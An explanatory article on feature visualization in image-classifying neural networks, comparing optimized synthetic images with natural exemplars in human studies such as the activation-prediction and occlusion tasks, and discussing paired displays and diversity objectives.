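# Feature visualizations made to look more natural, and how they compare with natural images in human tests

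## What feature visualizations are and the human test they failed

Feature visualization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a network, and a program adjusts the pixels of an image, step by step, until that part responds strongly. Researchers hope the finished image shows what the part responds to, such as fur or stripes at a certain angle. An older and simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that produce the strongest response. The question is whether a person learns more about the network from the optimized image than from the photographs.

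A vision network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes many numbers from the output of the layer before. The part under study, called a *unit*, is usually a channel, which is a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. A unit can also be a single neuron (that detector at one position) or a class output, such as the score for "white shark". A unit's *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image, and a higher number means a stronger response. For a channel, researchers commonly average this number over all positions. A *natural exemplar* is an unaltered photograph from a dataset that activates the unit strongly. A *feature visualization* is a synthetic image that a program has optimized to activate the unit strongly.

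In theory, synthetic images have an advantage over photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued in *Feature Visualization* that optimization separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside the causes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses dog eyes as an example. Almost every photograph of a dog's eye also shows the dog's face, so a viewer may not be able to tell from photographs whether the unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. An optimized image should include the face only if the face raises the activation.

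### The basic objective, and why it produces noise

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009. Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives image x. The aim is to find

x* = arg max f(x),

the image x* at which f is largest. The network's weights stay fixed throughout and only the image changes. Because a neural network is differentiable with respect to its input, a program can compute how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the activation, and then nudge every pixel in the helpful direction. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, a 2025 paper that follows Erhan's formulation, writes the step as

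x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x,

where η sets the size of the nudge. The process usually starts from random noise and repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. It will in general find a local maximum, a picture that no small change improves, with no guarantee that a quite different picture would not score higher.

The choice of f matters too. Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their images. To visualize a class, they preferred to maximize its raw score, before the network converts scores into probabilities, because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to reduce the evidence for other classes.

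Run as written, the procedure produces images that Olah and colleagues describe as "full of noise and nonsensical high-frequency patterns". High-frequency means that the colours flip from one pixel to the next. The unit responds very strongly to this noise, but people can't make sense of it. One reason is that the objective doesn't require the image to resemble a photograph. The optimizer searches all possible arrangements of pixels, almost all of which no camera would ever produce, and some of these excite the unit in ways that never occur in ordinary use. Olah and colleagues link the patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that cause a network to misclassify them.

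A second reason is the way networks shrink images as they process them. Many layers use a stride of 2, which means the detector moves two pixels at a time instead of one. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 16×16 image and a 2×2 detector with a stride of 2 and weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. The detector covers the image in separate blocks, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. If the objective is the sum of the outputs, the gradient at each pixel is that weight, so three pixels in every block get +1 and the fourth gets −1. These values form a regular grid that doesn't depend on the image's content, and an optimizer that follows the gradient adds this grid to the picture.

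Olah and colleagues suspected in 2017 that strides and pooling (another shrinking operation, which merges neighbouring values) were an important part of the problem, though they said they did not fully understand it. Measurements in *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) later supported this. They tracked the frequency content of the gradient through ResNet50, a widely used network, and found that high frequencies rose sharply at each max-pooling operation, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, so the cause is largely the architecture rather than training. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the high frequencies fell.

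So some pressure towards natural-looking images has to come from outside the unit. The general form, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write it, subtracts a penalty:

x* = arg max [ f(x) − λR(x) ].

R(x) is large for unrealistic images, and λ sets how much R(x) counts against the activation. Nobody has a formula for "looks like a photograph", so researchers use stand-ins. Early ones penalized differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurred the image a little after each step. Both methods suppress noise, but they also suppress edges, which are high-frequency features that many units respond to.

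Olah and colleagues described the available choices as a spectrum, based on how strongly they constrain the image. At one end there is no constraint and the result is adversarial noise, and at the other the image must come from the dataset, which amounts to showing natural examples. The more an outside constraint shapes the image, the more realistic it looks, but the harder it is to tell which parts of it are due to the unit. Every technique for making feature visualizations look more natural involves this tradeoff.

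### The method that became standard

The 2017 method relies mainly on changing the coordinates in which the optimizer works and making random changes to the image before every step.

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones, such as a slow fade from light to dark across the whole picture, to fine ones, such as stripes one pixel wide. The Fourier transform converts an image into a list of numbers that give the strength and position of each wave, and the inverse transform converts the list back. Olah and colleagues let the optimizer adjust this list instead of the pixels, with the frequencies rescaled so that all of them have equal energy. In photographs the broad waves carry far more energy than the fine ones, so after rescaling, a step of a given size changes the broad structure a lot and the fine detail only a little. The red, green and blue values of a pixel also tend to rise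 and fall together, so Olah and colleagues measured that correlation in the training images and chose colour coordinates that remove it.

Unlike a penalty, the change of coordinates leaves the objective unchanged, so edges and other fine detail can still appear if the gradient pushes for them consistently over many steps. Olah and colleagues could not settle whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads to different final images. The optimization kept improving slowly however long they ran it, which suggests that the change only speeds up the search. But with every other safeguard off, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce the noise.

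The second ingredient is simpler. Before each step the program shifts, scales and rotates the image by small random amounts. A noise pattern that excites a unit only when its pixels line up exactly with the network's strides loses its effect after a shift of one pixel, while an eye or a patch of fur survives the shift. Averaged over many steps, the gradient favours what survives. Fel and colleagues put both ingredients into one formula:

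z* = arg max E[ f( τ( F⁻¹(w ⊙ z) ) ) ], and then x* = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z*).

Here z is the list of wave coefficients that the optimizer adjusts, and w is a set of weights that boosts the low frequencies. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, τ is a random transformation, and E is the average over such transformations.

The 2017 article optimized its images for 2,560 steps with Adam, a common optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step, the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. The authors released the code as a library called Lucid, along with visualizations of every channel in the network GoogLeNet. Fel and colleagues credit the article with establishing feature visualization as a crucial tool for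 explaining networks. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses the method, including the random transformations, to picture the directions inside a network that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse".

### The activation-prediction task

For three years the case for these images rested mostly on how they looked. Critics asked whether the published examples were typical, and whether the constraints that made them attractive also made them unfaithful. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), a University of Tübingen study that appeared at ICLR 2021, measured how well the images explain a network's units to people. If an image explains a unit, a person who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new image.

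In each trial of their *activation-prediction task*, the participant sees nine images on the right of the screen that strongly activate a certain unit, and nine on the left that activate it very weakly or negatively. These *reference images* are the explanation being tested. In the centre are two new photographs, the *query images*, one from each extreme of the unit's range. The participant chooses the one they think also activates the unit strongly by clicking a confidence level from 1 to 3 beside it. There is no time limit, and the correct answer appears after every trial. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The task requires no knowledge of neural networks. The experimenters told lay participants that the images on one side were a computer program's "favorite images" and asked which of the two in the centre would be another favourite. On the project page, Borowski and colleagues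 simplify the question to which central image is more similar to those on the right.

The network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. This choice favoured the synthetic images, if anything, because Olah and colleagues had developed their method on that network, and Borowski and colleagues used the original code and trained weights with the published settings. When a display needed several synthetic images of one unit, they added a term that pushes the images to differ from one another. They took the natural exemplars from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, which they ranked by the unit's average activation.

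Experiment I had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks like InceptionV1. It covered 45 units, 36 chosen at random from across nine layers and nine hand-picked because they were easy to interpret. Each participant worked through the units with synthetic reference images, with natural ones and with none. Experiment II had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people, and covered 80 randomly chosen units from five layers. It also varied whether participants saw one reference image or nine, and whether they saw weakly activating images too.

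### What people could predict

Participants in Experiment I chose correctly in 82±4% of trials with synthetic references and 92±2% with natural ones. (The ± figures are two standard errors of the mean across participants, or roughly 95% intervals.) Without any references they scored close to chance, so feature visualizations do carry usable information about a unit. But Borowski and colleagues had included the natural photographs as a simple baseline for the synthetic images to beat, and the error rate was 8% with the photographs, compared with 18% with the synthetic images.

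Experiment II repeated the comparison with the same display of nine images from each extreme, and the gap widened. Participants scored 72±4% with synthetic references and 91±3% with natural ones. The score with natural images barely changed between the experiments, while the score with synthetic images fell by ten points. This may be partly because Experiment II had no hand-picked units and sampled fewer layers. When the only reference was a single strongly activating image, participants scored 64±5% with a synthetic image and 73±4% with a natural one (the paper's abstract gives 65±5% for the synthetic image). Scores were higher with natural images in all four kinds of display, and extra reference images helped more when they were natural.

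On trials they got right, participants in Experiment I also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references than with synthetic ones, and they reported high confidence much more often. Some said the synthetic images were exhausting to work out. In a separate task, participants used a slider to rate how intuitively a set of synthetic images explained a set of photographs for the same unit. The ratings varied widely around a neutral average, even though all three units came from those considered especially interpretable.

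Experts and lay participants did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs than with feature visualizations. Selection also mattered little, which weakens the suspicion that published visualizations make the method look better than it is because researchers pick the good ones. Participants did slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones, but the difference was not significant for feature visualizations (p = 0.18) or for photographs (p = 0.59). Pooling the two kinds of reference image gave a small but significant effect (p = 0.035). Participants did better with photographs even on the hand-picked units.

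Results varied a good deal between units. For one unit in a middle layer, only four of the ten participants in Experiment I answered correctly with synthetic references, while nine did with natural ones. For a unit in the last layer tested, nine answered correctly with synthetic references and four with natural ones. Ten answers per unit are too few for firm conclusions, but they suggest that natural exemplars explain units better on average, though not in every case.

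The laboratory sample was small, at 33 people, but later experiments also found an advantage for natural images. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task online in 2021 with 260 crowd workers and a subset of the units from Experiment I, and measured accuracy of 65±3% with synthetic references and 84±3% with natural ones. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that natural exemplars outperformed synthetic images in every network where they compared the two.

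### Whether the comparison was fair

An obvious objection is that the queries are photographs, which gives the natural references an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the unit. Someone who has just looked at nine photographs of striped fabric can pick out a tenth by general resemblance, whereas someone who has looked at nine swirling synthetic textures must first work out what a matching photograph would look like.

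Borowski and colleagues raised the objection themselves and gave two answers. First, the test should use natural inputs because the main purpose of explaining a network is to understand how it behaves on them. Second, advocates of feature visualization had claimed that optimized images can isolate more precisely what a unit is sensitive to because they do not have to look like real photographs. If so, these images should help people predict the unit's response to a photograph, but they did not help enough to match the baseline.

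The reply is persuasive about practice, since a person who wants to know which photographs will activate a unit should look at photographs, whatever the reason they work. It is less persuasive about understanding, because the task can't distinguish participants who understand what the unit detects from those who match pictures by overall similarity. Similar comments from reviewers and audiences led the same group to run a second test, in which people judged the effect of covering part of a photograph. Synthetic images had no substantial advantage over natural ones in that test either.

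The synthetic images also activated their units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so they may have been too extreme to be informative about ordinary inputs. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization early, when the activations matched. The resulting pictures were pale, looked no more like photographs and showed hardly any meaningful features, so matching the activations did not solve the problem.

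A more recent criticism is that the weakly activating images let people solve trials by elimination. Several participants in 2020 had mentioned sometimes doing this. If one query clearly belonged with the weakly activating images, the other had to be the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people could score this way. They kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. People still scored 60.0% for units of ResNet-50 and 53.6% for units of ViT-B/32, a newer transformer network, where guessing would give 50%. Scores on the task therefore overstate how well people understand a unit, and by different amounts for different networks. Elimination may also have widened the gap between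 photographs and synthetic images, if photographs make it easier. It can't have created the gap, because natural exemplars still led by nine points when the display had a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

Borowski and colleagues designed their experiment to get the best performance people could give, with queries from the extreme ends of each unit's range, so the scores are closer to an upper bound than to what a researcher would manage on everyday images. They concluded that new visualization methods should improve over the simple baseline of natural images. They also noted that they had examined only one method in depth, that of Olah and colleagues, and that it remained open whether other methods would do better.

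## Showing natural and optimized images side by side

If photographs are easier to interpret and optimized images are more precise, the simplest improvement is to show both. A *paired display* shows natural exemplars and feature visualizations of the same unit on one screen. It needs no new optimization method, and researchers were using it well before anyone measured how much either kind of image helps. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* set optimized images beside dataset photographs for many of its example neurons and recommended using the photographs to check interpretations of the optimized images.

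### What each kind of image leaves out

Pairing natural images with optimized ones can help show what a neuron responds to. If every photograph that activates the neuron shows a dog's eye in a dog's face, more photographs of the same kind won't reveal which of the two matters, because both explanations fit equally well. An optimized image of an eye on its own suggests that the eye is enough.

In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that optimized images show so clearly what causes a unit to respond. The constraints that keep an optimized image from becoming noise also influence what appears in it. The image shows only what produces the unit's peak response, so it is a poor guide to how the unit responds to other images, including ordinary photographs. Even an image that isolates the cause is no use to a viewer who can't recognize what it shows.

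Photographs partly make up for this. People can recognize what is in them, and a dataset search also finds images that activate the unit moderately, whereas optimization generally produces only extreme examples. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron for which both kinds of image were useful. A single optimized image had two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some further optimized images had no eyes, which made fur texture a better guess. The photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur. Someone who had seen only the photographs might have dismissed the spoon as a mistake by the network.

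This argument rests on a well-chosen example, so it doesn't show whether people in general predict a unit's behaviour better with both kinds of image. Borowski and colleagues listed the combination as something their activation-prediction task could test. The same group tested it a year later, but with a new task.

### Covering part of a photograph

The new task is based on the idea that a person who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how changing the image will affect the response. If the unit responds only to the dog's eye, covering the eye should change the response much more than covering the ear.

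In each trial of this *occlusion task*, the participant sees nine reference images on the left. On the right is a new photograph that activates the unit strongly, and below it are two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. The participant chooses the copy that activates the unit more, again by clicking a confidence level from 1 to 3. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The instructions describe the task as choosing the image the machine "favors", without mentioning units or activations. Their example is a photograph of a dog, a bird and some water, with a unit whose synthetic images contain birdlike shapes. One copy has the patch over the bird and the other over the dog, so the correct answer is the copy with the dog covered.

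Zimmermann and colleagues used a program to place the patches in the real trials. Each patch measured 90×90 pixels, which is 40% of the image's side length and about a sixth of its area, and had the average colour of the pixels it covered. The program tried every position and kept the two that gave the unit's lowest and highest activation, so the two copies differed in activation as much as a patch of that size allows.

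Covering part of a photograph could produce an image so odd that the network's response to it doesn't reflect its normal behaviour. To check, the researchers compared the network's five most likely labels for each photograph before and after covering, and the two sets overlapped for 97.8% of the images. They also checked whether participants could succeed just by matching object categories. This would rarely have worked, because the reference photographs seldom had the same label as the photograph in question.

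The network was again InceptionV1. The 18 units, two chosen at random from each of nine layers, came from Experiment I of the 2020 study. The photographs came from a random subset of about 600,000 ImageNet training images. For each unit, the photographs that activated it most strongly became the queries, and the next strongest served as references.

Five groups of crowd workers, with 50 people in each, saw different references:

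- **Synthetic:** nine feature visualizations made with the 2017 method, optimized to differ from one another.
- **Natural:** nine natural exemplars.
- **Mixed:** the five most strongly activating natural exemplars and four feature visualizations.
- **Blurred:** the nine natural exemplars, blurred everywhere except in one square patch. The program put the clear patch where it kept the unit's activation highest.
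- **None:** no references at all.

Every participant did 18 main trials, one for each unit, without feedback. The researchers mixed in three catch trials, hand-picked to be obvious. Before starting, participants who saw references had to get all four trials in a practice block right within five attempts. The researchers excluded anyone who failed this, missed more than one catch trial, always chose the same side, read the instructions in under 20 seconds, or took an implausibly short or long time overall. The group without references had looser time limits and no practice threshold. The groups saw the same ten sets of query images, with five people per set, so differences in difficulty between photographs can't explain differences between the groups.

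The two first authors also completed all ten sets of the task in all five conditions, and Zimmermann and colleagues treated these scores as an upper bound on what a motivated person who understood the task could achieve.

### No gain from the mixed display

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two experts | Crowd workers' time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67±4% | 69±5% | 7.1 s |
| Natural | 67±3% | 73±3% | 6.1 s |
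| Mixed | 67±3% | 68±4% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred | 66±3% | 70±4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60±3% | 62±3% | 3.9 s |

The paper's accuracy figures are slightly inconsistent. For synthetic images, the abstract gives 68±4%, but the results section and the project page of Zimmermann and colleagues give 67±4%. One sentence in the results also gives the top of the range for the other displays as 67±5%. These discrepancies don't affect the comparison, in which only the group without references differed significantly from the others (p < 0.05 on a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the rankings of two groups' scores).

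The crowd workers did no better with the mixed display than with photographs alone or synthetic images alone, and they took longer with it than with either. The two experts scored five points lower with the mixed display than with photographs. Two people are too few to establish that the mixed display was worse, but the order of the conditions makes their result harder to reconcile with a benefit from pairing. They did the mixed condition after the synthetic and natural ones, with the same query images each time, so any benefit from familiarity should have favoured the mixed display.

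The results also didn't support the first half of the case for pairing. If optimized images isolate causes and photographs don't, the synthetic group should have beaten the natural group on a task about causes, but the two groups tied. This is better than the activation-prediction task, where synthetic images did much worse than natural ones. Still, the case for adding them to photographs depends on their supplying something the photographs lack.

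The blurred photographs are a second test of the same argument. Blurring hides much of what merely accompanies the cause and directs the viewer to the part of the photograph that most affects the unit. If co-occurring features were the main obstacle, blurring should have helped, but it didn't. This is evidence against the idea that viewers were looking at the wrong part of the picture. It is weaker evidence about whether they could separate an eye from the face around it, because the clear patch was as large as the patches that covered the query photographs, and a square of that size can easily hold a dog's whole face.

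Zimmermann and colleagues also compared which copy people chose on each trial, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two people agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Average kappa was 0.33 between two people who both saw photographs and 0.14 between two who both saw synthetic images. People who saw the mixed display agreed with those who saw only photographs (0.30) about as much as they agreed with one another (0.29), and less with those who saw only synthetic images (0.22). This is only weak evidence that people given both kinds of image relied mostly on the photographs, because the synthetic group agreed so little among themselves that no other group could have agreed with them much.

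### Whether a gain could have gone unnoticed

Every display raised people's scores by only six or seven points compared with showing no references, which leaves little room for one display to do better than another.

People without references scored above 50% because photographs have a predictable structure. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well someone would score by following a fixed rule and ignoring the references. Choosing the copy with the patch farther from the centre gave 49%, no better than guessing. Choosing the one whose patch hid the less eye-catching region, according to a model of where people look, gave 61%. Choosing the one whose patch covered the plainer region, such as blue sky, gave 63%, as did choosing the one that left more of the main object visible. For that last rule, three of the authors judged which object was the main one, but they were often unsure, so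 the analysis had to fill in some answers at random in 58 of the 180 trials. Using the three authors' majority vote instead of averaging their separate scores raised the result to 70±2%, higher than any group of crowd workers scored with references.

The two experts, who had designed the experiment and had every reason to concentrate, reached 73% at best, which also suggests that the highest achievable accuracy was low. Whatever the display, accuracy was at or just above chance for most units and high for a few. One of the easy units apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern, which is visible in both photographs and synthetic images. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two patches differed more in their effects on the unit, especially for units in the network's pooling branches. When the effects were nearly equal, even someone who understood the unit perfectly might have had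 to guess.

The experiment found no measurable gain from pairing, but it could have missed a true gain of three or four points. The scores of the mixed and natural groups each have a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between them has a margin of roughly four. The data fit a loss of the same size equally well. A four-point gain would be more than half of the total improvement from the references.

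Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the exclusion checks were strict and crowd workers recruited through the same platform reproduced the large advantage of photographs in the activation-prediction task. The units themselves may partly limit how high scores can go. If many randomly chosen channels respond to something no person would recognize as a pattern, no arrangement of images will explain them well, and a researcher using paired displays on the same network will have the same trouble.

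### Replacing photographs instead of adding to them

The mixed display had nine images, like the others, with four synthetic images replacing four photographs. Keeping the number equal matters because Borowski and colleagues had found that people tend to do better with more reference images, especially natural ones. If the mixed group had seen nine photographs plus four visualizations and scored higher, the four extra images could have been the reason.

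But most researchers studying a unit already have its top photographs and want to know whether it is worth generating some visualizations as well, which this comparison doesn't test. In the experiment, the four visualizations replaced the sixth to ninth photographs, so the score could rise only if they helped more than those photographs did. If losing the photographs lowered the score by two points and adding the visualizations raised it by two, the result would be the tie that Zimmermann and colleagues observed. A direct test would compare nine photographs with nine photographs plus four visualizations. It would also need a third group with thirteen photographs, to separate the effect of adding visualizations from the effect of adding more images of any kind.

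I doubt the swap hides a large effect, though. The display kept the five strongest photographs, which presumably carry most of the information, and the synthetic group got the same score with no photographs. Which nine images people saw seems to have mattered little in this task.

The experiment also differed from the way the 2017 article used its pairs. The dog-fur example involved forming a guess from the optimized images, looking for photographs that might contradict it, and revising the guess. Crowd workers took about eight seconds on each mixed trial, including time to inspect the query images. A researcher who studies a unit for ten minutes may get more from the combination, but nobody has measured that.

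### Later studies that used combined displays

No published study appears to have tried a paired display in the activation-prediction task, although photographs and synthetic images differ most there and Borowski and colleagues first proposed the display for that task. When Fel and colleagues reused the occlusion task in 2023, they compared synthetic displays with one another and with no images, but didn't test photographs alone or a mixture. Others dropped synthetic images. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), which replaces the human participants with an automatic measure of image similarity, uses only natural images as references. The paper's reason is that feature visualizations had consistently scored lower in human studies. That is true for activation prediction, but the two kinds of image had tied in the occlusion task.

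Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the closest thing to a second test, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They retrained a ResNet50 so that certain triggers would cause specific mistakes. For instance, pasting a smiley-face emoji onto any picture made the network answer "bullfrog". They planted twelve of these faults, which are called trojans. They then generated images with nine tools and asked people to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each tool had its own survey of 100 people, and another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together.

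The combined display had the best average score, but not by a statistically significant margin. It also contained far more images than any single tool's survey, so even a clearly higher score could have come from the quantity of images rather than their variety. Eight of the tools produced synthetic images. The ninth searched for patches of natural images that fool the network when pasted into another picture, rather than for the photographs that activate a unit most. Nobody in the study saw plain natural exemplars, so the study didn't test whether optimized images add anything to them.

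The study suggests a better reason for pairing than the one Zimmermann and colleagues tested. If no photograph in the dataset has an emoji pasted on it, no natural exemplar can reveal that an emoji triggers the fault, but an optimized image could. The occlusion task can't measure this advantage because its query photographs come from the same dataset as its natural references. But the standard method, which uses the Fourier coordinates of the 2017 article, was among the least helpful of the nine tools at revealing such triggers, and no single tool led people to the right trigger more than half the time.

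By 2026 some researchers routinely used a combined display. Colin and colleagues explained each pattern a network had learned with a synthetic image made by MACO (the method Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023), nine natural exemplars and nine heatmaps that marked where the pattern was present in each photograph. Participants then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the pattern or described it in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median click score ranged from 71 to 86 across six networks, so people learned something from the display. But the study aimed to compare networks and showed every participant all three kinds of image, so we can't tell from the scores what the synthetic image contributed. Much of what participants learned may have come from the heatmaps. Heatmaps also offer another way around the problem of the dog's eye, because a bright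 spot on the eye in an ordinary photograph suggests that the rest of the face matters less.

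## Optimizing a varied set of images for each unit

Adding photographs can show more of what a unit responds to, and so can optimizing several images for the same unit and making them differ. A single optimized image shows one way to excite a unit, but many units respond to several things. A class output for "grocery store", for example, has to respond both to rows of fruit and to the front of the building.

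Rerunning the optimizer from new random noise doesn't help much, because it tends to find the same image. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem using two kinds of cell in the brain's visual cortex. Both respond to a small patch of stripes at a particular angle, but a simple cell responds only when the light and dark stripes fall in the right places, whereas a complex cell responds wherever they fall. In a realistic model of a complex cell, the response stays above 80% of its maximum as the stripes shift, but it is slightly stronger at one position than at the rest. The optimizer settles on that position and produces a single striped patch, just as it does for a simple cell. The patch is correct, but it hides the main difference between the two cells. When Cadena and colleagues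 optimized six images for the model cell without also optimizing for variety, four showed the stripes in the same best position.

A single image can also blend several things. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of an image-generating network, describes a channel whose strongest dataset examples all show animals, of various species. The images optimized for that channel mix eyes, noses, paws and feathers.

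### The diversity term

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues optimized a small batch of images together, with a *diversity term* in the objective that rewards the images for differing from one another. They took their measure of difference from artistic style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting.

First, the program runs each image through the network and records how strongly every channel in one layer responds at every position. From these responses it computes a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of channels:

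G_ij = Σ (response of channel i × response of channel j), summed over all positions.

An entry is large when its two channels respond strongly in the same places. Because each entry sums over positions, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where in the image.

The program then writes each matrix out as a list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of images. To do this, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the product of the lists' lengths (the length is the square root of the sum of squares). For Gram matrices the answer always lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 when two images contain the same patterns in the same proportions. The diversity term is the negative sum of these similarities:

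D = − Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) cos(G_a, G_b).

The program maximizes the images' total activation plus λD, where λ sets how much variety counts relative to activation.

Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for fur and one for eyes, and an image has only two positions, left and right. Image A produces a fur response of 2 and an eye response of 1, both on the left. The fur–fur entry of its Gram matrix is 2 × 2 = 4, the two fur–eye entries are 2 × 1 = 2, and the eye–eye entry is 1 × 1 = 1. Listed together, the entries are (4, 2, 2, 1), and the length of this list as a vector is √25 = 5. The table compares image A with some alternatives.

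| Image | Fur (left, right) | Eyes (left, right) | Gram matrix as a list | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 1 |
| A, moved to the right | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Eye moved away from the fur | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 1 | 0.82 |
| Fur only | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 |
| Less fur, more eye | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 0.64 |

For the last row, the calculation is (4×1 + 2×2 + 2×2 + 1×4) / (5×5) = 16/25 = 0.64. The objective rewards changing the mix of fur and eyes, but not moving the whole pattern sideways.

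If the batch consists of two copies of A, then D = −2, because the sum counts each pair twice. Replacing one copy with the last image in the table raises D to −1.28, a gain of 0.72. With λ = 10, this adds 7.2 to the objective, so the replacement is worthwhile if it lowers the total activation by less than 7.2.

In GoogLeNet, the term produced four different curved shapes for one unit and several types of ball for another. For a third unit, it produced cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call a unit like this, which responds to several unrelated things, *polysemantic*.

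### Differences that don't matter to the unit

The main drawback of the term is that it can add features the unit does not respond to. In the same example, suppose the unit responds to fur but not to eyes, and both images in the batch show only fur. Their similarity is 1. If the optimizer adds an eye to one of them, the similarity falls to 0.80 and D rises by 0.4, while the unit's activation stays the same. Adding the eye therefore raises the objective even when λ is tiny, and a viewer may conclude that the unit detects eyes.

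Olah and colleagues saw that pushing the images to differ can make unrelated features, such as eyes, appear. The images may also differ in unnatural ways. For the unit that responds to balls, a viewer might want one image of soccer balls and another of golf balls, but the diversity term rewards any change in the mix of patterns, whether or not it matches a real category. The term could take many forms, and they did not yet understand much about the benefits of each.

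### Starting from clusters of photographs

An earlier method takes its variety from photographs instead. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) applied it to a version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. To visualize a class such as "bell pepper", they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class and recorded the 4,096 numbers each produced in a late layer. They compressed these numbers into a two-dimensional map on which similar photographs lie close together, and divided the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre. Each average was a blurry image that preserved little more than the general layout and colours, and the optimizer started from it instead of from noise. For a unit inside the network, they clustered the 1,000 validation photographs that activated it most strongly.

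Images for the bell pepper class included a single red pepper on a white background, green peppers on the plant and a group of yellow peppers. Those for the movie theater class showed rows of seats inside and the façade by day and by night. Nguyen and colleagues argued that earlier methods had produced odd colours and disconnected fragments partly because they combined all these versions in one picture.

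With this approach, the differences between the images correspond to differences between real photographs, so the objective doesn't reward adding an eye just to make the images differ. But the starting image doesn't always determine the result. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper, the optimizer produced what looked like a whole one. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be easier for the optimizer to reach. For some units in the later hidden layers, starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. The researcher also has to choose the number of clusters by hand. Olah and colleagues wrote that this approach had "limited success" and proposed their diversity term as a simpler alternative.

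Nguyen and colleagues judged the quality of their images by eye, which they acknowledged was subjective. They argued against the simpler option of clustering the photographs and showing those, because photographs don't reveal what the unit has learned about a class. For example, if the unit doesn't respond to the stuffing in a stuffed pepper, the optimized image may leave it out. The argument is reasonable but needs a test in which people see either the optimized images or photographs from the same clusters. Recent work on polysemantic units still relies on dataset images to find a unit's different meanings. *DUNE* (2026) collects the image regions that activate a unit most strongly, assuming that the unit's different concepts will appear among them.

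### Using variety to find what a unit ignores

Cadena and colleagues also optimized a batch of images together, but with a different measure of variety. They maximized

Σ f(x_i) + α Σ log P(x_i) + λ min d(x_i, x_j).

P(x_i) is the probability that a model of natural images assigns to image x_i, and α sets how much weight this gets. The distance d measures how much the responses to two images differ in the layer just before the unit's own. The last term contains only the smallest distance between any two images in the batch.

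They chose the smallest distance over the average because an average can hide duplicates. For example, the distance between two images of stripes for the complex cell can be measured by the shift between their stripes, where a shift of 180° swaps light and dark. If three of six images sit at 0° and three at 180°, the average distance over all 15 pairs is 108°. It is also 108° if the six are evenly spaced 60° apart. The smallest distance is 0° in the first case and 60° in the second, so only the smallest distance favours the set that covers the whole range. The 2017 diversity term adds up the similarities of all pairs, so it protects less against near-duplicates.

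To set λ, Cadena and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time. For each unit in a trained network, they kept the largest value that left the average activation above 90% of its maximum. They set this limit because they wanted to find changes to an image that barely reduce the unit's activation. In one layer of VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier, they could increase the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100, depending on the unit, without losing more than 10% of the activation. This was not possible in a network with the same design but random weights, so the tolerance comes from training. One VGG-19 unit responded to a dark grid at any position and angle. Another responded to a circular shape in a particular place, in many colours and a range of sizes.

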